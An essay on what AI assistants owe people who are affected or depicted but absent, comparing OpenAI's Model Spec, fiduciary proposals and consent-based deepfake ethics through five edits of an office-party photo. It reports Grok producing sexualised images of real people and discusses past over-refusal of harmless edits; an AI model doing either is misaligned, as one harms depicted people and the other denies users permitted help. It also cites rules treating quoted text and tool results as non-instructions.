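# How AI assistants should weigh the interests of people who are depicted or affected but absent

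## The people a request affects without including them

Many of the requests people make to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini concern somebody else. A woman pastes in her father's hospital letter and asks what it means. A manager wants help wording a complaint about a member of staff. A student uploads a holiday photo and asks the assistant to make a friend in it smile. The father, the employee and the friend all have an interest in the response but no say in it. Neither the companies that build assistants nor philosophers agree on what an assistant owes these people.

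### Principals and absent people

A principal is a party whose instructions the assistant should act on. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave, lists three kinds: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. It distinguishes these principals from people whose interests Claude should weigh without taking their instructions. In its translation example, the person who wants the translation is a principal and the person on the other side of the exchange is not.

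An absent person is someone whose interests a request affects but who takes no part in the conversation. Unlike the other party in a translated conversation, they can't protest if something goes wrong. A depicted person is an absent person whose face, body, voice or likeness appears in the material that the assistant edits or makes. The father with the hospital letter is absent but not depicted, while the friend in the holiday snap is both. Someone can be absent in this sense even if they are sitting across the desk while the user types about them. A user who uploads a selfie is not absent, because they are taking part in the conversation.

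### How absent people come in

In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) mapped how assistants designed around one person end up involving others. For this scoping review, a survey of what a research literature covers, they searched work from January 2022 to September 2026. They narrowed 4,086 database records to 48 studies and found 10 more by searching Google Scholar and following citations. From these 58 studies they drew 118 "risk instances", each a traceable case in which a single-user assistant involved another person and an identifiable risk followed. The studies had their own evidence for 94 of the instances; the other 24 rested on argument.

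Chen and colleagues sort the instances into five pathways. In shared and collaborative use, several people deal with the same assistant, as when a family has one account. In AI-mediated interaction, one person's assistant writes to, negotiates with or gathers information from other people. Shared infrastructure connects users who never meet. In one case, two people ran the same application in separate sessions, but both sessions relied on a temporary data store that did not distinguish between them. The last two pathways reach people who never operate the assistant: information-mediated involvement, in which information about them appears in a user's files and messages, and sensing-mediated involvement, in which a microphone or camera picks them up.

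Chen and colleagues counted 123 assignments of people to roles, since an instance can involve more than one person. Only 23 were indirect, 8 of them through information and 15 through sensing (a category that also includes people exposed to what an assistant produced or did). Chen and colleagues warn that their counts describe the literature and not how often harm occurs, so the figures don't show that absent people make up a fifth of those affected. Their categories also differ from the ones used here. The 100 direct assignments include 41 for recipients and interlocutors, people on the receiving end of an assistant's messages or actions, many of whom presumably had no part in the conversation that prompted them. Picture editing is not among the twelve contexts in the review. The 23 is better read as a sign that researchers have looked mostly at people who share an assistant.

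The most ordinary way a request affects absent people is by exposing information about them. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interdependent privacy" for cases in which one person's privacy depends on what others decide to share. For example, uploading a contact list exposes everyone on it. The paper cites a real chat log in which a journalist pasted in WhatsApp messages containing other people's information to get help with an article. An assistant with access to a user's email, messages and calendar can also infer something sensitive about a friend by combining scattered details, even if no single message reveals it.

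An assistant that senses its surroundings can collect information about other people without the user choosing to share anything in particular. Note-taking assistants record everyone at a meeting, and wearable devices pick up what passers-by say. A voice assistant may mistake a bystander's remark for part of the user's request.

Images deserve separate treatment because people make so many of them. By May 2026, users had made more than 50 billion with Google's Nano Banana models. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, analysed 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people used these models. The researchers, who work at Google, relied on aggregate summaries with a mathematical privacy guarantee and never looked at a picture or a prompt. Nearly 80% of requests in the conversations they class as social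 and viral involved people. That figure includes selfies and invented characters, so it does not measure how many requests involved absent people. Still, groups of requests with titles like "Playful Baldness Transformations in Image Editing" suggest that the people depicted include many friends and colleagues.

Advice or action can also affect an absent person. Somebody who asks whether to report a neighbour, or how to break off an engagement, is asking about a decision that could affect another person, even if they upload nothing. Assistants now act for users as well as advising them. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes voice agents, in the Qwen app and from the phone maker Honor, that ring restaurants and make appointments for consumers. The person who answers talks to the agent but had no part in its instructions.

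### What absent people lack

Users have some protections simply because they are present, such as knowing that an assistant is at work. The people on a user's contact list don't know this, and Hussain and colleagues point out that nobody notifies them or gives them a chance to opt out. Guidance that calls for notice may leave it to the user. For example, guidance for wearable AI can rely on wearers to alert those around them, but Chen and colleagues cite doubts about whether wearers do this reliably. The working safeguards Chen and colleagues found for affected people mostly limit what a device captures, for instance by filtering out incidental speakers. Real-time consent and an opt-out for bystanders are still proposals.

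If the assistant misunderstands a user, the user can say so in the next message. Anthropic wants Claude to find the most plausible reading of what its principals want and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, but only the user is there to answer. If the user describes a colleague as lazy, the colleague cannot reply that he was off sick. The standard training format does not help because it normally has a place for only one user, as *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) explains.

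Absent people also usually get little from the service. When a user asks for help with a complaint about an employee, the user gets a well-worded complaint and the employee bears the risk that it is unfair. An absent person can benefit, as a father might if the assistant helps his daughter understand his letter, but that benefit depends on her choosing to use the assistant in his interest.

Harm is also hard to undo. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) is an interview study about deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images or videos of real people. One participant had used an app with her boyfriend to make playful videos of the two of them kissing. They separated, she married, and he sent the videos to her husband. She knew the videos existed, but a person who never hears of a picture has even less chance of limiting where it goes.

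*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) draws on interviews with 12 people who influence AI systems without having a direct contract with one. It presents three conditions of meaningful participation as a ladder, with each condition depending on the ones below it. The first is enough information to decide, the second is a free chance to agree or refuse, and the third is agency, the capacity to shape what comes of taking part. One interviewee, a volunteer moderator, knew that AI developers trained models on her community's posts, but she could only leave the community or put up with it. Another took a paid moderating job that the company had described as "slightly challenging" and found herself watching footage of the war in her home country.

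The study interviewed researchers, developers, activists and data workers, so it is not evidence of how people feel about appearing in someone else's photograph. Its ladder still applies to them, and the typical absent person ranks below the volunteer moderator, who was on the bottom rung.

Users may still care about the absent people their requests affect. *Imago Obscura* (2025) presents a tool that points out privacy risks in images, and people who tried it began to think about the consent of others in their pictures. One reconsidered a photograph they had already shared after remembering that somebody in it was particular about privacy. An assistant can therefore learn about an absent person's interests from the user, if the user happens to think of that person.

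### Five edits to one photograph

A single example makes it easier to compare views about all this. A user uploads a photograph from an office party. It shows a colleague, Ben, with a stranger in the background. The user asks the assistant for one of five edits:

1. Brighten the picture.
2. Remove the stranger.
3. Give Ben a silly hat, for a leaving card.
4. Put Ben in swimwear.
5. Show Ben asleep at a desk, in an image that the user will send to a manager as real.

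Edit 1 is a request to change the lighting, and Ben has a stake in still looking like himself afterwards. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran 84 portraits through three openly available editors with 20 instructions. None of the instructions mentioned skin colour, yet 62–71% of the results had lighter skin. The rate was 72–75% for portraits of Indian and Black people, against 44% for White people. AI models scored the results. Human raters who checked a sample confirmed the racial disparity but saw an average shift less than half as large. The instructions asked for things like the look of a doctor or a cleaner, so the rates may not hold for a plain request to brighten. Still, the results show that an editor can change a person's appearance in ways nobody asked for.

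Requests like Edit 2 are common. In the study *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), 12 people edited their own photographs with AI, and 29 of their 133 requests were removals, including "Remove the people in the background." The stranger might be glad to be removed from a picture they never posed for, or the picture might be their only proof that they were at the party. The user probably can't ask them. The edit can also make the record of the evening less accurate. One participant had a crowd removed and lost the pier that had helped her recognize where she was, and *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024) reports that AI-edited images can implant false memories in people who see them.

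Adding the hat means weighing a small matter of Ben's dignity against a small kindness, and Ben will presumably see the card. Most of the 12 photo editors treated faces as off limits but were more relaxed about clothes; one of them put her partner in a Hawaiian shirt much like one he owned. Adding a hat is more like changing a shirt than changing a face. But whether it is funny depends on Ben and on things the photograph does not show, such as whether he has just lost his hair to chemotherapy. The women in the Bangladeshi interviews overwhelmingly rejected the idea that deepfakes are harmless fun, because a picture can spread beyond its original setting and be used for harassment. Their worst cases are far more serious than a leaving card, but someone can still photograph a card and post it.

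Edit 4 raises the question of who decides how much of Ben's body his colleagues see. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examines sexualised images of real people that users of the social network X requested from the chatbot Grok. It treats them as a form of image-based sexual abuse, which covers making or sharing nude or sexual images of a person without their consent. Swimwear is ordinary at a pool, and Ben may have posted beach photographs himself. The user may add that Ben is in on the joke, but the assistant cannot check that from the conversation.

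Edit 5 would pass any test based only on the image, since Ben is dressed and doing something everybody does. But his job may be at stake, and the user means to deceive the manager, who is a second absent person. If the user sent the same picture to Ben to tease him about Monday mornings, it would deceive nobody. The assistant can tell the two cases apart only by what the user says about the purpose, and a careful user would not mention the manager.

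There are four main views on how an assistant should handle such requests. The first is that it should follow the user within fixed rules about output that no user instruction can override. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules of this kind from defaults that users or developers can change. The second is that the depicted person's permission should come first because, as *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) argues, a deepfake made without consent overrides a person's authority over their own image. The third is that the assistant should weigh everyone's interests, much as Anthropic tells Claude to use judgement about the wellbeing of people who are not its principals. The fourth is that some information, especially genetic information, belongs to several people at once, so none of them may decide alone who gets to know it.

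## The view that the assistant should follow the user within fixed limits

On this view, an assistant should do what its user asks unless the request breaks one of a small set of rules that no user can lift. Those rules and the law protect absent people, and the assistant does not otherwise take their side. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, is a detailed working version of this view.

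### Why an assistant might serve only its user

Much useful writing is unwelcome to the people it concerns. A tenant complains about a landlord, a daughter writes a memoir that portrays her mother badly, and a cartoonist draws a minister in a nappy. Nobody expects a word processor to block this work. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI called the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". If the assistant is such a tool, users are entitled to its help with work that the people depicted would rather not see.

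The assistant is also badly placed to take the subject's side. A model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), and it rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere. For example, when a manager wants help with a complaint about an employee, the assistant has heard only the manager's side and, unlike a personnel department, cannot question everyone involved. It does not know whether the employee has already had two warnings, or whether the company will hear his account before it acts. If the assistant toned the complaint down for his sake, it would be guessing, and a wrong guess could hurt a manager with a real grievance or the colleagues who have been doing the employee's work.

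Written rules also make an assistant more predictable. OpenAI argues that they condense many judgement calls into guidance, which makes responses to similar requests more consistent. They also let outsiders debate what a model should refuse. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to do this, and the decision would be left to the model. This chance to object may be the best thing the view offers absent people. Ben cannot speak up in the conversation about his photograph, but he can read the published rules beforehand and complain that they would let a colleague edit him into swimwear. His influence is small, because OpenAI invites comments but makes the final decision.

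OpenAI has another reason for keeping its models out of such disputes. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey according to its own idea of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Its goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative.

The model also does not have to catch every misuse. OpenAI treats the model's behaviour as one layer of protection alongside usage policies, monitoring and enforcement. Somebody who reviews an account may notice that it has been used to make altered pictures of forty different women, which no single conversation would reveal. A court can also take evidence from both sides and award damages.

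### Lawyers and fiduciaries

Lawyers already work in roughly this way. Rule 4.4 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which US states adapt for their own lawyers, forbids a lawyer to use means whose only substantial purpose is to embarrass, delay or burden a third person. It also forbids gathering evidence by methods that violate that person's legal rights. Under the official comment on the rule, a lawyer must put the client's interests above other people's but may not disregard those people's rights. A lawyer may therefore write a letter that causes someone great distress, provided the client has a proper reason for sending it.

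The rule requires lawyers to respect a third person's rights and refrain from spite, which is a much easier test to apply than weighing that person's interests against the client's. A picture of Ben in swimwear that served only to humiliate him would fail this test. The picture of him asleep would fail under the neighbouring Rule 4.1, which bars lawyers from knowingly making false statements of material fact to third persons.

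Assistants lack some of the safeguards that help justify a lawyer's partiality. In legal disputes, the other side often has a lawyer too, and a judge hears both. A lawyer also has a licence to lose and usually has time to find out whether the client is telling the truth. But plenty of legal work involves no judge. When a man disinherits his son, the son has no lawyer present, and few people think the father's lawyer should argue the son's case.

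Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes that conversational assistants should be fiduciaries of their users. A fiduciary must by law act in another person's best interests, as a doctor must for a patient. The duty exists because the patient depends on expertise that he cannot check, and Erickson argues that assistants designed to seem like attentive advisers put users in a similar position. A fiduciary assistant would disclose conflicts of interest. For example, if a user asked Grok about Elon Musk, it could point out who owns it. Erickson accepts that a tool may be unable to bear duties and suggests that the companies that design and deploy it could bear them instead.

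The proposal shares the fixed-limits view of whom the assistant should serve but puts less weight on fixed limits. Erickson criticises today's guardrails as impersonal and wants an assistant that considers the user's wellbeing and gently challenges bad impulses. A fiduciary assistant might well talk the user out of Edit 5, since forging evidence against a colleague could easily get the user fired, but any benefit to Ben would be incidental.

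Erickson says little about people like Ben. A fiduciary could refuse illegal or highly unethical acts, and one consideration in deciding which acts to refuse is whether the harm falls on others. But the proposed duty of privacy is owed to the user. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the assistant would not pass on what a user told it without the user's explicit permission. If a user had told it about her sister's miscarriage, it would need permission from the user, not the sister, to share that.

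### The chain of command

OpenAI's October 2025 text gave every instruction a level of authority, with higher levels overriding lower ones. The company calls this ranking the chain of command.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages it adds to a conversation | Root rules; OpenAI's system messages can also change the Spec's system-level rules |
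| Developer | Companies that build on the models, and some defaults in the Spec | Higher levels; developers can explicitly change the defaults |
| User | Users, and some defaults in the Spec | Higher levels; users can explicitly change the defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Any higher level, even by implication |
| No authority | Quoted text, images, tool results and the assistant's own messages | These do not count as instructions unless a higher level gives them authority |

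Absent people have no level of authority over the assistant. Their words can reach it only inside other material, such as a message the user pasted in. If Ben had written "please don't put this photo anywhere" in that message, the assistant would not be bound by his request, but could learn from it what he wanted.

Ben's protection comes from the root-level rules, which are mostly prohibitions. OpenAI intended them to stop the model from contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm, breaking the law or undermining the chain of command. The preamble aimed more broadly to prevent serious harm "to users or others", but OpenAI has since explained that the preamble does not directly instruct the model, though it can help to settle ambiguities. Harm to others therefore matters mainly where a specific rule covers it. One of OpenAI's "red-line" commitments was to safeguard individuals'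 privacy "in their interactions with AI", but on a natural reading this covers users and not Ben, who has had no such interaction.

Within the fixed limits, users can waive most of the defaults. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to "roast" them, meaning to insult them for fun, and the model should generally do so despite a lower-level policy against abuse. That makes sense because the policy protects the user who is waiving it. Letting a user waive a default that protects somebody else is harder to defend, but the chain of command does not distinguish the two cases.

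### Privacy and the material a user supplies

The October 2025 rule on privacy barred the assistant from answering requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available somewhere online. Context mattered, so the assistant could give out a public official's office number but not a personal one.

OpenAI made an exception for transforming material that the user had supplied, for instance by translating, summarising or reformatting it. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the exception in the February 2025 version covered restricted content, including sensitive personal data, but never sexual content involving minors. In the Spec's example, a user pastes in the alumni directory of a local college group and asks for a list of the names and phone numbers. The assistant should produce the list and presume that the user has permission to use the material.

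If the same user had asked the assistant to find those phone numbers, the privacy rule would have applied. But this user already has the numbers in the directory, so a refusal would keep nothing secret and would only make the user type them out. That effort may protect people slightly, since someone who has to type out four hundred numbers may decide against pestering the people listed. But it would also burden users organising a reunion, who must be far more common than users planning to pester people.

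### Why OpenAI relaxed its image rules

OpenAI made a similar choice about pictures in March 2025, when it added image generation to ChatGPT through GPT-4o. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise effort to prevent real-world harm. She argued that employees of AI companies should not be the arbiters of what people may create, and she thought that they overrated risk. Staff would catch themselves asking whether the world needed better memes when people could use the same memes to hurt somebody. She considered that question flawed because it required people to justify small, everyday pleasures against hypothetical worst cases. She also argued that refusals cause losses nobody sees, such as jokes and inventions that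 never come to exist.

These are good arguments against timidity in general, but they are less convincing when one person gets the pleasure and another bears the risk. Jang's examples of past over-caution included refusals to make a person in a picture heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian. She objected that such refusals implied there was something offensive about being heavy or looking Asian. That is fair, but someone who sees nothing wrong with being heavy may still not want a colleague to circulate a picture edited to make them look heavier. The new policy addressed whether an attribute is offensive, but not the separate question of whether the depicted person would mind the edit.

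OpenAI did give depicted people one power, creating an opt-out list for anyone its models could depict rather than deciding who was important enough to deserve protection. This suits a film star, whose face a model may have learned from thousands of pictures. But once users can upload photographs, the models can depict anybody, and Ben would have to know about the list before the party. OpenAI would also need a way to recognise him in a stranger's upload, presumably by keeping a record of his face. A reader asked underneath the post about opt-outs for "normal" figures. Jang wrote that the company chose stronger protections for people under 18, putting caution ahead of creative freedom for at least one group.

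### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, help people to act for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change on the grounds that models, as they take more consequential actions, need to understand human intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Faithfulness to the user's intent remains the foundation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protecting.

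Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command essentially the same. Two of the changes matter to absent people. OpenAI's explanation of the purpose of root rules now puts more emphasis on preventing lawbreaking and the exposure of private personal information, and less on preventing physical harm. Mowshowitz dislikes this shift, but it favours absent people, because exposure is the most common way a request affects them. The other change weakens their protection. OpenAI moved the control of side effects from root level to user level, so a user can explicitly override it. Side effects are the unintended consequences of an assistant's actions, and they often affect other people when the assistant sends messages or makes bookings. The move may make little practical difference, given how much users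 could already authorise.

The value of care comes closest to recognising absent people directly. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it means the model should pay attention to the circumstances of "those affected", respect relevant social and professional norms, and produce dependable work. "Those affected" is broad enough to include Ben. However, paying attention to his circumstances is weaker than weighing his interests against the user's, and users can change the default guidance on social norms.

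Professional norms may help absent people more than a general instruction to care about them. A competent adviser helping a manager write a complaint about an employee will suggest including dates and specific incidents and leaving out gossip. This makes the complaint fairer to the employee and easier for the manager to defend, so an assistant that follows the same norms does not have to take sides.

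The new text also calls for contextual integrity, the idea that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes OpenAI's example, in which a user has told the model about her pregnancy in an earlier conversation and the model must not mention it when later drafting an email to her colleagues. This protects the user's own secret. The same norm ought to keep her sister's pregnancy out of the email, but the case is harder if the user asks the assistant to include it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model learns little from them about difficult cases, and the pregnancy example seems open to that criticism.

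In another example, OpenAI observes that a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. It wants the model to raise such considerations where appropriate, without treating its own prediction as the user's decision. The recipient may also benefit, but the model raises the concern because of what the user would want on reflection. OpenAI also says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

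### The five edits under this view

On this view, the assistant would brighten the picture, remove the stranger and add the hat, because the user supplied the photograph, the edits transform it, and no fixed limit forbids them. In Edit 1, following the user's request faithfully also protects Ben, because someone who asks for a brighter picture has not asked for Ben to have lighter skin. In Edit 2, the assistant would remove the stranger without considering whether they would mind. It should not ask the user to defend the joke about the hat. OpenAI illustrates this attitude with a tobacco company's business plan, which the model should help write without first raising the ethics of tobacco.

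Whether the assistant makes edit 4 depends on the company's rule. If the rule bars sexualised pictures of real people and counts swimwear as sexualised, the assistant refuses, even if the edit was Ben's idea. If the rule bars only nudity, the assistant makes the picture, even if Ben would be mortified. The user's assurance that Ben has agreed makes no difference unless the rule takes consent into account, as some image policies do.

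In Edit 5, a user who says the picture will go to a manager as real has described a plan to deceive, and quite possibly to defame, so the assistant can refuse under the rule against helping to break the law. If the user doesn't mention the plan, the assistant provides the picture, and Ben must rely on the manager, the employer's procedures and the courts. These may protect him well enough if the manager confronts him, because he can say that he was never asleep at that desk. But if the manager passes him over for promotion without telling him why, he may never learn about the picture.

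### Permission that nobody is there to refuse

The main objection is to the presumption of permission. Courts often use presumptions, but they usually let the person who stands to lose rebut them. When an assistant presumes that the user may alter Ben's picture, Ben is the one with the motive and knowledge to object, and he is absent. The presumption therefore goes untested in the cases where it is false. Good faith towards a user has little downside when the user bears the risk, as the would-be tobacco merchant mostly does at the planning stage, but here Ben bears it.

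If the assistant knows too little to overrule the user on Ben's behalf, it also knows too little to conclude that Ben has agreed. Enforcement after the event generally requires a complaint or something visibly wrong in the picture. A reviewer can't tell from a picture of Ben in swimwear whether he laughed at it or has never seen it.

Defenders can reply that the presumption is usually true and that the alternatives would not reveal when it is false. If an assistant required users to confirm they had permission, liars and honest users would both type "yes", so the requirement would inconvenience the reunion organiser while barely slowing the stalker. A gentler option is to ask once, in sensitive cases, whether Ben knows. The 2026 Spec leaves room for this, since Cornelißen reports that it tells the model to state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive. The question would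 not stop a liar, but it might make a thoughtless user reconsider, as the privacy warnings in Imago Obscura did.

The reply is more convincing for directories than for photographs. When the assistant reformats the alumni list, it gives the user the same facts in a tidier form. When it edits a photograph to show Ben in swimwear or asleep at a desk, it creates a new picture of something that may never have happened. The user's right to hold the original photograph does not determine whether they may have the new one. An exception that treats both tasks as transformations of the user's own material is therefore too broad, unless separate limits on images cover such edits.

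How strict those limits should be depends on the stakes. Suppose an edit benefits the user by *b*, a share *p* of the people in such pictures would object, and an unwanted edit harms each objector by *h*. Allowing every request does more good than harm as long as *p* × *h* is less than *b*. If an unwelcome hat does five times as much harm as the joke does good, allowing hats does more good than harm as long as fewer than a fifth of the people depicted would object. If an unwelcome swimwear picture does a thousand times as much harm, the threshold falls to one in a thousand. Nobody knows the true figures, but the calculation shows why a sensible company might presume permission for hats and refuse swimwear.

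It also shows that the view still involves weighing people's interests. The company does this in advance, for whole categories of request, so the assistant doesn't have to do it case by case. That seems a reasonable trade-off for the small edits that make up most of the traffic. But somebody who thinks that Ben's likeness is his own to control will object to the weighing itself, however it comes out, because it lets the amusement of many users justify a wrong done to him.

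## The view that the depicted person's permission comes first

On this view, an assistant should not make a new picture of Ben unless he has agreed to it, however much the user would enjoy the result. Altering somebody's likeness can wrong them even if it does them no harm and nobody else ever sees it. *Deepfakes at Face Value* compares this to trespass. A man who lets himself into your house while you are away, and leaves without touching anything, has wronged you although you are no worse off. Philosophers call this a bare wronging, a breach of somebody's rights that harms none of their other interests. If an unauthorised picture can be a bare wronging, a company that considers only how many people would object and how much they would suffer will overlook that wrong.

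On this view, the technology is acceptable when the depicted person agrees to its use. People can agree to any picture of themselves, even one that will probably harm them, and someone losing their voice to a degenerative disease can authorise software to speak in a copy of it.

### A picture that nobody else sees

Much of the later debate uses a test case from the philosopher Carl Öhman. A man takes ordinary videos that a woman has posted of herself online and feeds them to a program that makes a pornographic film of her. The technology guarantees she will never learn of the film and nobody else can see it. Öhman expects most people to think the man has done something wrong. Yet most people also accept private sexual fantasies about real people, and it is hard to say how the film differs from one. Öhman calls this the pervert's dilemma. Young (2026), in *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not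 to Be Simulated*, finds a similar puzzle in an episode of *Star Trek* in which an engineer builds interactive copies of his colleagues for his own amusement.

Öhman answers that each deepfake pornographic film gets its moral significance from the wider practice, which helps to degrade women. According to Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, the security company Deeptrace found in 2019 that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and that 99% of those used women's faces.

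*Deepfakes at Face Value* accepts that this explains why such films are bad for women but doubts that it explains everything wrong with them. If a rich, straight, white man depicted in one also has a complaint, it must rest on something other than the oppression of women. Öhman thinks that a male politician's interest in not appearing in such a film is less legitimate than an actress's, so the dispute depends on how strongly one feels that the man has been wronged. The dispute matters for Ben because an argument about the treatment of women would give him little protection.

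### Wrongs that depend on an audience

Several accounts explain well what is wrong with spreading a fake but have trouble explaining what is wrong with one that stays hidden. Story and Jenkins, two philosophers whose view *Deepfakes at Face Value* criticises, argue that people have a right against others tampering with their social identity, which is roughly who they are in other people's eyes. Someone who distributes a picture of something that did not happen violates this right by taking away some of the depicted person's control over their relationships. A fake film that a man keeps on his own computer does not take away that control. Story and Jenkins accept this consequence and say it is not obvious that he has done anything inherently wrong.

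In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, De Ruiter (2021) asks whether the depicted person would object, whether the deepfake deceives viewers and what its maker intended. De Ruiter gives the most weight to the first question, because our faces and voices are central to how others know us and our sense of who we are. De Ruiter draws on writing about face transplants and on the testimony of women who found themselves in fake pornography, including Kate, who described desperately wanting to say "That's not me!"

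De Ruiter holds that such a film wrongs its target even if the target is the only person who sees it, but Kate did see hers. If the woman in Öhman's case never sees the film, it has not affected her sense of herself or her standing with anyone else. De Ruiter also relies on Kant's principle that we must not treat people merely as means to our own ends, which can be violated even if no one else sees the film. That principle may cover the hidden film, but anyone who applies it there must explain why a man who only fantasises about the woman is not using her as well.

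Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, describe three harms, one of which is "virtual domination", the power to make a real person's image do whatever the maker likes. Members of a Reddit forum, for example, casually ordered deepfake films of particular actresses in particular sex acts. This harm could arise even if the maker never shows anyone the film, since he has that power either way.

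Rini and Cohen's second harm, "illocutionary harm", is forcing somebody to say something they should not have to say. They illustrate it with a legend, almost certainly untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson wants to spread a rumour that an opponent has sex with pigs. An aide objects that nobody will believe it, and Johnson replies that he just wants to make the man deny it. Ben would suffer a milder version if the picture of him asleep reached his manager. He would have to defend himself against something made up, and Rini and Cohen would count that as a harm even if the manager believed him at once.

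Ben might not be sure that his denial is true. The third harm is "panoptic gaslighting", a campaign of fakes that makes someone doubt their own memory. Rini and Cohen cite an experiment in which people who saw faked video of themselves cheating in a gambling game signed false confessions, and many invented reasons why they might have cheated. One picture of a nap is not a campaign, but a tired man could easily believe that he had once nodded off at his desk. This weakens the claim that Ben can always correct the record. But both harms require somebody to see the picture, so neither explains what is wrong with a hidden one.

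### Consent to the making of a picture

Benn argues that making a sexual picture of someone requires their consent, whatever happens to the picture afterwards. Consent to sex does not include consent to being recorded, so someone who uses a hidden camera to film a couple having sex in a holiday flat wrongs them.

A deepfake does not record a real sexual act, so Benn has to show that it is still a picture of the person. A picture can be of somebody because it looks like them, or because it has a material connection to them, meaning it derives from a photograph taken with them in front of the camera. Resemblance alone may not be enough. If an ant crawling across sand happens to trace the face of Winston Churchill, it has not depicted him. But a blurred photograph of your feet is a photograph of you even if nobody could recognize you in it.

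Doctoring a photograph doesn't necessarily break the connection. Victorian studios routinely removed freckles and slimmed waists, and a phone can now apply a filter before it takes the picture, so no unaltered original exists. Benn concedes that enough changes would break it, for instance if an artist used one pixel of your skin colour in a picture of somebody else. But a deepfake that keeps Ben's face is well short of that, so it needs his consent if it is pornography.

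The argument does not depend on evidence of harm, which is an advantage because researchers have found it hard to establish pornography's effects. Its main limitation is its scope, since Benn expects it to extend to advertisements and fake political speeches but does not work out how.

*Deepfakes at Face Value* offers a broader theory, that people have an interest in being the only source of the acts that others attribute to them. In its example, you owe a man £50 and intend to pay, but he steals your chequebook and forges a cheque for exactly that amount. He gets only what you owe him, yet he has wronged you, because the payment was yours to authorise. Now suppose somebody uses a body double and a pornographic actor's face to copy, frame by frame, a scene the actor really performed. The copy shows nothing false and reveals nothing private. On this theory, the actor still has a complaint,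 because somebody else made a performance that others will attribute to the actor.

This theory also has an answer to the pervert's dilemma. A fantasy stays in somebody's head, while a deepfake is an object made by processing another person's face, and rules between people can govern the making of objects. The dispute is over whether that difference matters when nobody will ever find the object. *Deepfakes at Face Value* admits to a "genuine intuition stalemate" here and offers its theory to readers who already think the hidden film is wrong. Young, who writes about interactive replicas rather than edited photographs, concludes more modestly that somebody who builds a replica of a real person, talks to it once and deletes it may have done that person a weak wrong, which other considerations could easily outweigh.

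An assistant can act sensibly without settling this. In practice, nobody can guarantee that a picture will stay hidden, and the assistant usually has no control over it after producing it. So even someone who thinks that only sharing the picture wrongs Ben has reason to want the safeguard in place when it is made.

### Consent in law

US law has long let performers control the commercial use of their identity, under what is called the "right of publicity." In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), the Supreme Court sided with a human cannonball whose act a broadcaster had televised without his permission. As *Deepfakes at Face Value* points out, this right is mainly about money, so it would help Ben little unless his colleague put the picture in an advertisement.

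Laws on intimate images come closer to the permission view, but they require consent for different acts. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person, including a realistic fake, without that person's consent. It also gave online platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. When the image shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that publication caused harm or that the publisher intended it to. The hidden film would therefore not violate the Act.

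The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further by making it an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult who does not consent, whether or not the maker shows it to anyone. The maker is not liable if they reasonably believed that the person consented. This is close to Benn's position because it treats making the image as the wrong and consent as the test.

Both statutes concern intimate images, so neither would cover the picture of Ben asleep. In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a broader protection that would give everyone a right against others sharing realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice without consent. The proposal allowed for satire and parody. It regulated sharing but not private creation, so it did not go as far as the claim that an unseen picture can wrong somebody.

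### How companies obtain permission

A company could adopt the permission view by writing it into its terms. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (July 2025) barred users from editing pictures of any real person "without their explicit consent". Taken literally, the rule would stop a user from brightening the office-party photograph until both Ben and the stranger had agreed. But it made the user responsible for getting consent and described no way of checking. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should presume that the user has permission to use material such as the alumni directory.

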